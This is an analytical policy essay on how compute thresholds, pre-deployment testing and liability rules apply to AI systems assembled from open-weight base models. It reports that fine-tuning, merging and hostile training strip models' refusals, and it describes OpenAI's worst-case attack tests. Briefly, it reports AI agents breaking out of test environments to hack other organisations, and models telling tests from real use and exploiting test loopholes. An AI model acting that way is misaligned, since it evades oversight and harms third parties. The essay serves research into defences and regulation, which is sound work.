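| | Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something |

Providers may estimate the total by any method they judge accurate to within 30%.

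### The one-third rule

Most companies that modify somebody else's model do not become its provider. To decide whether one does, the Commission asks whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its single indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

A modifier who exceeds that threshold usually has to document only the changes and the new data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the full duties. The Commission's reason is that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

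The threshold is relative to the compute used in the original run because larger models need more compute to process the same training data. Full fine-tuning uses as much compute per token as the original run did, so a third of the compute allows a third as many tokens, which would be about five trillion for Kimi K2.

A modifier who can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other. Not knowing the figure is usually a disadvantage. If the original model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a company that knows this can use 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it before becoming a provider, ten times as much as a company that doesn't.

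The Commission accepted in 2025 that few modifications would reach the threshold and called the criterion primarily forward-looking. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) also reports that the EU's AI Office, which applies these rules, expected them to cover very few downstream developers. Composer 2 is probably an exception, since by Cursor's figures its extra training used nine times the threshold amount of compute.

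### Amendments and enforcement

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed many rules on high-risk uses of AI. None of the changes listed in the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects the compute thresholds, and the National Law Review notes that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

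In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. These are its best-known inquiries so far, and they do not concern modification. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. If the Commission has trouble applying the Act to the two best-known developers, it will have more trouble applying it to a chain of small modifiers.

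### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes compute from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Unlike the European one-third rule, SB 53 sets no minimum size for later training to count.

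But the law's duties fall on a "frontier developer", which it defines as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computation on the model. On an ordinary reading, a company that adds a little training to another developer's frontier model is not a frontier developer, even though the model it releases is a frontier model. The heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

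New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs. That version also covered a model trained on a frontier model's outputs if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that would bring it close to California's law. To the extent that New York has adopted California's definitions, it counts later fine-tuning as California does.

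A federal reporting threshold of the same size lapsed in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

### How far most modifications fall below the lines

By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about one two-millionth of the 10²⁵ threshold. If the model's developer pre-trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the original run took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. To reach that, the fine-tuner would need five trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many.

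Merging takes even less compute. Combining 12 versions of that model by task arithmetic takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations, at three operations per parameter of each version. The merged model would use as many operations to generate 18 tokens of text.

The Commission counts the compute used to train the models in a merge towards the merge's total. Twelve fine-tuning runs of the size above add only 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The guidelines don't specify that a shared base model counts only once, but the Commission is very unlikely to have meant otherwise. Counting the same pre-training run 12 times would give 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly the threshold for systemic risk, for a merge that anyone can make at home.

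Even a general model with modules from several sources can stay below the lowest European compute threshold. Ai2's FlexOlmo started from a seven-billion-parameter model whose training on a trillion tokens took about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. Each of its seven modules added at most 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the total is at most 6.6 × 10²² FLOP.

| What was trained or changed | Training compute in FLOP | Compared with 10²⁵ |
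|---|---|---|
| Tool or skill added to a model | None | – |
| Merge of 12 eight-billion-parameter models | 3 × 10¹¹ | About 1/30 trillion |
| Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1/2 million |
| LoRA adapter for Kimi K2 on 100 million tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1/770,000 |
| FlexOlmo, base and seven modules | At most 6.6 × 10²² | 1/150 |
| Kimi K2, pre-training | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1/3 |
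| Composer 2, including its base | At least 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times |

So the rules ignore nearly everything that downstream developers do, as the Commission intended. It wanted to spare people who fine-tune models from paperwork, and the experiments with public adapters and merges suggest that most of these changes add little general capability. Series of larger changes are the harder cases.

### Modifications that add up

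Suppose a base model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, half the threshold for systemic risk, and five companies modify it in turn. Each trains the previous company's version with 30% of the original compute, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Modification | Total so far | Addition as a share of the original | Addition as a share of the version it started from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 23% |
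| 3 | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 19% |
| 4 | 1.10 × 10²⁵ | 30% | 16% |
| 5 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 30% | 14% |

Together the companies have added 150% of the original model's training compute, and the fourth company's addition took the total past 10²⁵ FLOP. But no single addition reaches a third of the original model's compute, whichever version counts as the original.

The guidelines treat this differently depending on who does the training. If the original provider did all five rounds, or paid others to do them, all five would count in full as training of the same model, and the provider would have to notify the Commission before the fourth round finished. If one outside company did all five, the outcome is unclear, because the guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification" without specifying whether several modifications by the same company count as one. The Commission would have good reason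 to add them up, since otherwise a company could avoid the rule by pausing between rounds.

If five separate companies are involved, the guidelines do not combine their work when deciding who is a provider. The fourth company's cumulative total would exceed 10²⁵, because the total includes the training behind any weights a developer starts from. But the one-third criterion would not make that company the provider, so nobody would clearly have the duties that come with systemic risk.

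Even a single modification is enough to take a model over the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold if the base model was trained with between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP and the modification adds just under a third of that compute.

The Commission could still treat a modifier as a provider below the one-third threshold, because that threshold is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the change is significant, and a modification that takes a model past 10²⁵ FLOP could count as significant whatever its relative size. This is harder to argue given the FAQ, which says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass one third.

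California's law has a similar gap. If the base model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and five companies each added 30% of that, the total would be 2.25 × 10²⁶, more than twice the threshold. Each company would have used only 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations and would not be a frontier developer.

These chains are hypothetical, and few downloads on Hugging Face are of models more than one step from their base. Each step in the European example would also cost millions of dollars. A rule that added up the compute from every step would be a sensible precaution, but it would need reliable records of which models were built from which, and Hugging Face often lacks them.

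### Other ways to stay under a threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to gain capability without crossing a compute threshold and proposes a remedy for each. The Commission's guidelines, published after the paper was written, have settled some of its questions.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed remedy | Treatment in the EU guidelines |
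|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | No general estimate | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute | Counts in the total, but a modifier becomes a provider only above one third |
| Learning from an existing model | Up to about 10 times | Cover the new model if its teacher crosses the line, or lower the line tenfold | The teacher's training need not count |
| Enlarging an existing model | 20–76% | Lower the line by half or more | The starting model's training counts, with no allowance for the saving |
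| Using more computation per request | About 100 times, and more in mathematics and code | Convert the excess into training compute and add it | Not counted |

The 15% figure comes from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from the compute used to train it. In the version that Pistillo and Villalobos use, error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. With 15% more compute, error is multiplied by 1.15^−0.15, or about 0.98, which is a 2% reduction. They chose 2% because it is about the smallest reduction that stands out from the random variation between training runs. By the same formula, a third more compute reduces error by 4.2%, and 150% more reduces it by 12.8%.

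They would apply the 15% test to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate", which would cover the chain of five. This would place little burden on small developers. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP cost roughly $100 million when they wrote, so only a developer spending more than $15 million on fine-tuning such a model would exceed the threshold.

However, the formula describes additional training on broad text, and well-chosen training can achieve more with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method called UL2R that drastically improved a language model's performance using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. A limit of 15%, like one of a third, can catch a company that retrains a model and calls it fine-tuning, but not an unusually efficient improvement.

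Distillation, in which a model learns from an existing one, leaves the widest gap in the European rules. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, never releases it, and uses its outputs to train a smaller student model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer keeps those outputs private, it has to count the computation that produced them. For a teacher with 100 billion active parameters and a trillion tokens of output, that is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer does not have to count the teacher's training, so the student's total is 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the threshold.

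Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate that distillation cuts compute tenfold is probably too high for a general rule. In the one experiment they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. Their simpler remedy, to cover a distilled model whenever the model it learned from crosses the threshold, doesn't depend on the estimate. New York's legislature took a similar approach in its 2025 bill.

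### Does compute still track capability?

Critics also argue more broadly that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a system can do. Sara Hooker, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, objects that thresholds ignore many techniques that greatly improve performance but use no training compute. For example, Li and colleagues tested skills that improved agents' results without any training.

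Computation during use makes the problem worse. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per request can substitute for training it with about 100 times as much. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP normally needs around 10¹¹ FLOP to answer. If someone spends 10¹⁴ instead, Pistillo and Villalobos would treat it as a model trained with 10²⁶, far above the European threshold. The benefit usually levels off after that, except in mathematics and programming. Much smaller increases can also help a lot, as GLM-5.3's repeated attempts at programming tasks showed.

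The proposed remedy, adding the equivalent training compute to the total, would be hard to apply to an open-weight model. Its developer can't know before release how many attempts each user will pay for, and the same model could be below the threshold on one company's computers and above it on another's. Cost limits how many attempts users make, since a thousand times the computation makes each request about a thousand times as expensive, but someone looking for one serious software vulnerability might be willing to pay that.

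Training methods also improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 takes about 3.7 × 10²³ in 2026, half the compute used to train the eight-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. A fixed threshold would then miss more and more models as capable as those it was meant to catch.

The threshold also catches more models that are no longer exceptional. Around 20 models appeared to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among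 the experts who supported a revision. The Commission can change the number without a new law, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

Raising the threshold would reduce paperwork for ordinary models but weaken oversight of assembled systems. Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, would cross 10²⁵ FLOP after pre-training on 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than Moonshot used for Kimi K2. It would need 160 trillion tokens to cross 10²⁶. If Europe raised its threshold to California's level of 10²⁶, it would therefore probably exempt one of the strongest open-weight models, and whatever people build on it, from the heavier duties.

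### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept most of these criticisms. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Pistillo and Villalobos say a threshold is meant to select models for closer attention, not to measure how dangerous they are. Compute suits this purpose because developers know it early and a threshold limits closer attention to a manageable number of companies. At the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10²⁴.

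On this view, assembly is less of a threat to compute thresholds than it may appear, because an assembled system still depends on a base model. If the base crossed the threshold, its developer has already had to test it and reduce its risks. The evidence on modules partly supports this view, since most of a system's general ability usually comes from its base. Merging public models barely improved on the base, and in *SkillsBench* the gap between the best and worst models was about twice the average gain from skills.

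A compute threshold is useful as a first filter only if another check follows it. For models that the threshold misses, the European law relies on the Commission's power to designate them by other criteria. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). For assembled systems, the criteria should take priority, because even a better threshold would miss most of these systems. Regulators could also attach duties to large AI companies instead of to individual models.

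The defenders' argument also requires that the base models people build on cross the threshold and that regulators can hold those models' developers to the rules. This may not be true of three kinds of base model.

Pre-training Kimi K2 took less than a third of the compute set by the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and Cursor turned its successor into Composer 2, a programming model close to the frontier. The European rules can cover Composer 2, because Cursor's own training was large enough to make the company a provider and to take the total past the threshold. Under California's law, Composer 2 would count as a frontier model only if its total were more than eight times the minimum estimate. The rules work less well when the improvement takes little compute. A small base model with good tools, many attempts per task and a narrow purpose can become dangerous in one field without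 any training that a regulator would count. A compute threshold would miss such a system, and only a test of the finished system would find the danger.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. One such model is Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which was released in July 2024 and trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that modifies it today becomes a provider only if it adds more than 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Until the deadline, there may be nobody who has to meet the systemic-risk duties for a system built on it. This gap will mostly close as the deadline passes and people move to newer base models, but copies of the old weights will stay in circulation.

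**Base models whose developers are out of reach.** The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A foreign provider of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, even if the weights are open. These rules give the Commission considerable influence over a company with European customers, but much less over a developer that publishes its weights and earns nothing in Europe, because a fine would be hard to collect and an order to withdraw the model would not delete copies people have already downloaded.

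The guidelines address one version of this problem. If a developer has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. Regulators then have a company they can act against, but it may be a small one that did not train the model, has never seen the training data and cannot repeat the original developer's tests. If the developer has not ruled out use in the EU, it remains the provider, and a European company can build on the model without taking over any of the developer's duties, as long as its own changes stay below the compute threshold.

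## Pre-deployment testing when the final system is assembled later

A compute threshold can help a regulator choose which models must be tested. But developers test a base model in the weeks before release, when most of the adapters, merges, skills and tools that people will add to it don't exist yet.

### What a test of one part can establish

Testing a base model for dangerous abilities gives a minimum estimate of what systems built on it can do. If the model can complete a dangerous task in a plain scaffold, people who build on it can nearly always do the same, because they can leave out their additions. A failure is weaker evidence about the final system, because it applies only to the tools and number of attempts tested. Adding a search tool or a good skill might have been enough for the model to succeed.

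The refusal rate measured before deployment is not a minimum for the final system. A model that refuses 99 out of 100 harmful requests might refuse only 80 after a company fine-tunes it on tax questions, and anyone who has the weights can deliberately train it to stop refusing.

Modules are harder to test alone. An adapter does nothing until someone adds it to a base model, and results from testing it on one version of that model may not hold for the next. A reviewer can read a skill, but its effect depends on how well the model follows it. People can also do harm with a combination of models that are each safe alone.

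Test results are an unreliable guide to how a model will behave in real use, even when nobody changes it after testing. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that reliable pre-deployment testing has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in tests. The review also cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

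### Counting the combinations

Suppose a model hub has 100 adapters for one base model, and people use up to three at a time.

| Adapters used together | Calculation | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 100 × 99 ÷ 2 | 4,950 |
| Three | 100 × 99 × 98 ÷ 6 | 161,700 |
| Total | | 166,750 |

At one hour per test, a single machine would need 19 years to test every combination. Uploading one more adapter would add 5,051 combinations. If users can also apply each adapter at three strengths, there are over 4.4 million versions to test. Real libraries can be larger. Liu and colleagues collected 958 public adapters for one Llama model, which allow more than 146 million combinations of up to three.

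The experiments with recycled adapters and merged models suggest that most combinations add little or nothing, which makes these numbers less alarming. If the danger usually comes from a single adapter, testing each of the 100 adapters alone will find most of it. Testing every pair as well brings the count to 5,050 tests, or 3% of the total, and misses only those combinations that become dangerous when all three adapters are present.

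Random sampling is less reassuring. If a tester tries 3,000 combinations at random and finds no dangerous ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 are dangerous. Up to about 167 of the 166,750 combinations could still be dangerous. Someone looking for a dangerous combination will also start with the adapters for chemistry or hacking rather than choose at random.

The argument that most combinations of modules add nothing also applies only to ability, because a module that adds no useful ability can still weaken a model's safeguards.

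### Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Researchers usually measure refusals by sending a model a fixed list of harmful requests and having another model judge the answers. The attack success rate is the share of requests that get an unsafe answer, so 30 unsafe answers to 300 requests give a rate of 10%. A well-trained chat model starts with a rate near zero.

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They were not trying to make either model less safe, but the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

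Narrower training can have a similar effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes LoRA fine-tuning of two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Both models became substantially less safe, though the drop was smaller than after training on harmful material. The paper's method, which protects the internal structure behind refusals during fine-tuning, kept much more of the safety and about the same mathematical ability. A downstream developer can therefore avoid much of this loss, but only if they know to look for it.

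Fine-tuning trains a model to make the answers in the new dataset more likely. A set of mathematics problems contains no harmful requests or refusals, so training on it does nothing to maintain the model's refusals, which helps explain why they can be lost. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism that directs harmful requests towards a refusal. On this account, the model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which would explain why developers can often restore refusals afterwards.

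Standard tests can also miss changes in other kinds of safety. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A company that gives its support agent a friendlier tone and reruns the usual benchmarks could miss the increase in errors.

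### Merging and quantization

Merging can dilute safety training. If only one of two parent models has had safety training, merging them equally halves the changes from that training. Only testing the merged model can show whether it will still refuse harmful requests.

Hammoud and colleagues found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) that several popular merging methods passed on the parent models' unsafe behaviour along with their expertise. Including examples of safe answers in the data that guided the merge reduced the problem. But people who merge models have mostly chosen recipes by their scores on knowledge and reasoning. Hitit and colleagues also used tests of this kind, so their results don't show whether the one altered model in their study caused any merges to stop refusing.

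*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists both merging and quantization among the changes known to impair safety. Testers therefore need to check whether the original model's results, at least those on refusals, still hold for a quantized copy, even though quantization adds no ability. There is less evidence on merging and quantization than on fine-tuning, and according to the paper, researchers have not yet tried either one as a deliberate attack on models built to resist modification.

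### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can't test every modification, but it can try to make the most dangerous one itself. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying to raise the biology and hacking abilities of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as far as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

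OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether the modified model would reach the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High", and whether the release would significantly advance what people could already do with open-weight models. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged below High, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to allow for attackers who get around its safeguards.

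| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge in biology | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
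| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek |
| Professional-level hacking contests | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

The written test on biological threats shows most clearly why testers needed to examine the modified version. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model scored above the human expert baseline of 20%. Testing only the released version would have shown that its refusals worked, but almost nothing about its ability to answer the questions.

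Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the web-browsing tool. In hacking, where the original model had never refused and browsing rarely helped, the extra training made little difference. Other attempts to improve the model's performance, such as having it choose the best of several next steps, added no more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose an intruder on a live system.

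OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities available from open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

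The researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated those models and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. They may have underestimated gpt-oss too, because they used simple scaffolds and fairly small training sets, and didn't try putting back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data. Four points is a small allowance for scaffolding gains, given that good skills later raised some agents' pass rates by more than 20 points on other kinds of work.

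Comparing each new model with existing ones can hide a gradual rise in risk, and better experiments wouldn't fix this. If each new open-weight model is three points more dangerous than the last, each developer can truthfully report a small additional risk, even though the level rises by 30 points over ten releases. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that developers should also consider the absolute risk.

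As far as Casper and colleagues know, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it under hostile fine-tuning before release.

### Filtering the training data

Another approach is to make the base model a poor starting point for dangerous modifications. Fine-tuning a finished model to refuse, or to suppress what it knows, hasn't worked well. Defenders often report that a model withstands thousands of steps of hostile training, but Casper and colleagues found that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Removing dangerous material from the data before pre-training seems to give longer-lasting protection, because the model never learns it.

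In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They listed terms associated with hazardous biology, and their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of them. That was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A more selective version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

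The researchers measured knowledge with questions that are related to biological weapons but not dangerous themselves. They first had to correct the test, because a model could get 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right by picking the longest answer. On a version in which the model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

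The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as the best defences added after training. They also still lacked the dangerous knowledge after ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, while circuit breaking, a leading defence added after training, quickly stopped working. If a base model lacks dangerous knowledge and ordinary adapters don't supply it, most of the 166,750 combinations will lack it too, and testers can concentrate on modules trained on relevant material.

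The protection is still cheap to attack. The hostile training took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour, and used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. An attacker with that much money could probably afford ten times as much training. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable data to be harder to get than computing time. The dataset they used, including its tests, cost over $200,000 to make and covered only harmless stand-ins for the dangerous topics.

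### Newer methods and a puzzling difference

Two studies from 2026 tried to strengthen the method, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, so that a page about cheese could lose a sentence about infections and keep the rest. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models that raise concern are much larger.

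Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to data filtering. They removed medical documents from the pre-training data, and after every 50 normal steps they took one step to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered one.

| Model size | Filtering documents | Filtering words | Suppressing knowledge after training | Filtering documents and suppressing during training |
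|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest model size, the attack needed 2.09 million tokens against suppression during training, about 20 times the 100,000 it needed against document filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pre-training data. The 100,000 figure also seems hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtered models resisted attacks of 305 million tokens.

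The two studies define recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialist questions. Glarou and Jaggi tested whether it could predict the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model can improve at that quickly by picking up the papers' vocabulary and style. In Glarou and Jaggi's longer attacks, the model with suppression was still worse at medical questions than the model with filtering alone, well after it had caught up on predicting text. So a claim that a model withstands a certain number of tokens means little unless it specifies the test for recovery.

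### What filtering can't prevent

The most serious limit for assembled systems is that a model can use information it didn't learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the right passage, and the filtered models did well when given that passage. A search tool could supply such passages automatically. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using them, but no combination of defences withstood hostile fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. The danger is smaller when the information is easy to find, since a person could find it with a search engine instead.

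Filtering training data is also better at removing factual knowledge from a model than at removing tendencies. Removing toxic text has not reliably made models safer, perhaps because a model can produce insults without specialised knowledge. It is also unclear whether filtering could limit a model's hacking ability without making it worse at defending software, because attack and defence draw on much of the same knowledge.

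Results for frontier models are even less clear. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After OpenAI removed both models' refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology. A lighter filter may leave too much hazardous material in the training data of a much more capable model.

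### Testing the base model with a safety margin

If nobody can test the final system, the developer can set a safety margin to allow for later improvements. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can solve 60% of the tasks on some test. With a margin of 15 points, the developer treats it as dangerous at 45%. This approach requires one round of testing, done by the organisation with the most computation and the best knowledge of the model, while it can still withhold the model.

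Some developers of closed models already add safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that three leading developers did this for new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons. They could do so fairly cheaply, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can add filters and still sell access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch such filters off, so its developer may have to withhold the model, filter its training data or limit access.

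The main drawback of a safety margin is that it keeps useful models from people. If the limit is 60% and the margin is 15 points, a developer withholds every model that scores between 45% and 60%, although most of them might never cross the limit. A wider margin blocks more of these models.

The main way this fails is that the margin turns out to be too small. A developer can base it on the average gain from skills and scaffolds, but an attacker will look for the largest. The gains also keep growing after release, as people invent better tools for the same weights. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for the copies of gpt-oss-120b that people have already downloaded, and they download it over three million times a month.

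Releasing a model in stages can improve a developer's estimate of how much others could later add to its capabilities. Casper and colleagues suggest giving a limited group access first and watching for unexpected uses. If a developer lets outsiders fine-tune a model and connect tools to it on the developer's own computers for three months, it can measure some of the gains it would otherwise have to estimate. This delays the full release, and it can't reveal techniques invented later.

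### Testing deployed systems again

The alternative is to test the assembled system itself and repeat the test whenever the system changes. This catches problems that a margin can't, such as refusals that disappeared during fine-tuning, bad medical advice that came with a friendly tone, or a new tool that lets an agent act on its mistakes.

The main drawback of testing the assembled system is that the tests must be repeated as it changes. Cursor has released updates to its Composer models several times a day. At three updates a day, a company whose full evaluation takes a week would have 21 newer versions before it had the results for the first. A practical scheme would run a short automatic check on every update, including a list of harmful requests, and save the full evaluation for larger changes, such as a new base model or a tool that can spend money. Someone would still have to track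 the small changes, because together they can amount to a large one. Some changes also happen without the company's knowledge, because other firms own the tools the system uses.

Downstream developers may not be able to test the final system well. Williams and colleagues point out that they may lack the access to the underlying model, or the information about it, that they need to identify risks. A company that adapts a model for dentists, for example, is also unlikely to employ anyone who can test whether it would help someone make biological weapons. The original developer has that access and information but can't predict every modification.

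Model hubs could do some of the testing, at least for popular models. Checking refusals takes little compute. At one minute per model, 100 machines could check three million models in three weeks. Testing against hostile fine-tuning takes far more. If each attack took 34 chip-hours, as in *Deep Ignorance*, testing every model would cost about $300 million at $3 per chip-hour. Testing only the 44,000 repositories that account for 99.2% of downloads would cost about $4.5 million. The real cost would differ, since many of these repositories don't hold language models and some hold far larger ones, but a large company or a government could afford it.

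The main failure of repeated testing is that it reaches only people who cooperate. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it won't submit the resulting system for evaluation or upload it to a hub. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to address severe dangers before release, through hostile testing of the kind OpenAI did and with a safety margin wide enough to allow for better tools. Repeated testing is more useful for products, where an identifiable company can fix or withdraw a system that fails.

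## Who could be made responsible for an assembled system

Testing a system, keeping records of its parts and withdrawing it when it fails all cost money, and a law has to assign these duties to someone. For a large single model, the developer is the obvious choice. For an assembled system, lawmakers could choose the developer of the base model, the people who modify it, the company that offers the result to customers, or the sites that distribute the parts. They could also regulate the largest AI companies as organisations, whatever models they release. One law can combine several of these approaches.

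### The base developer

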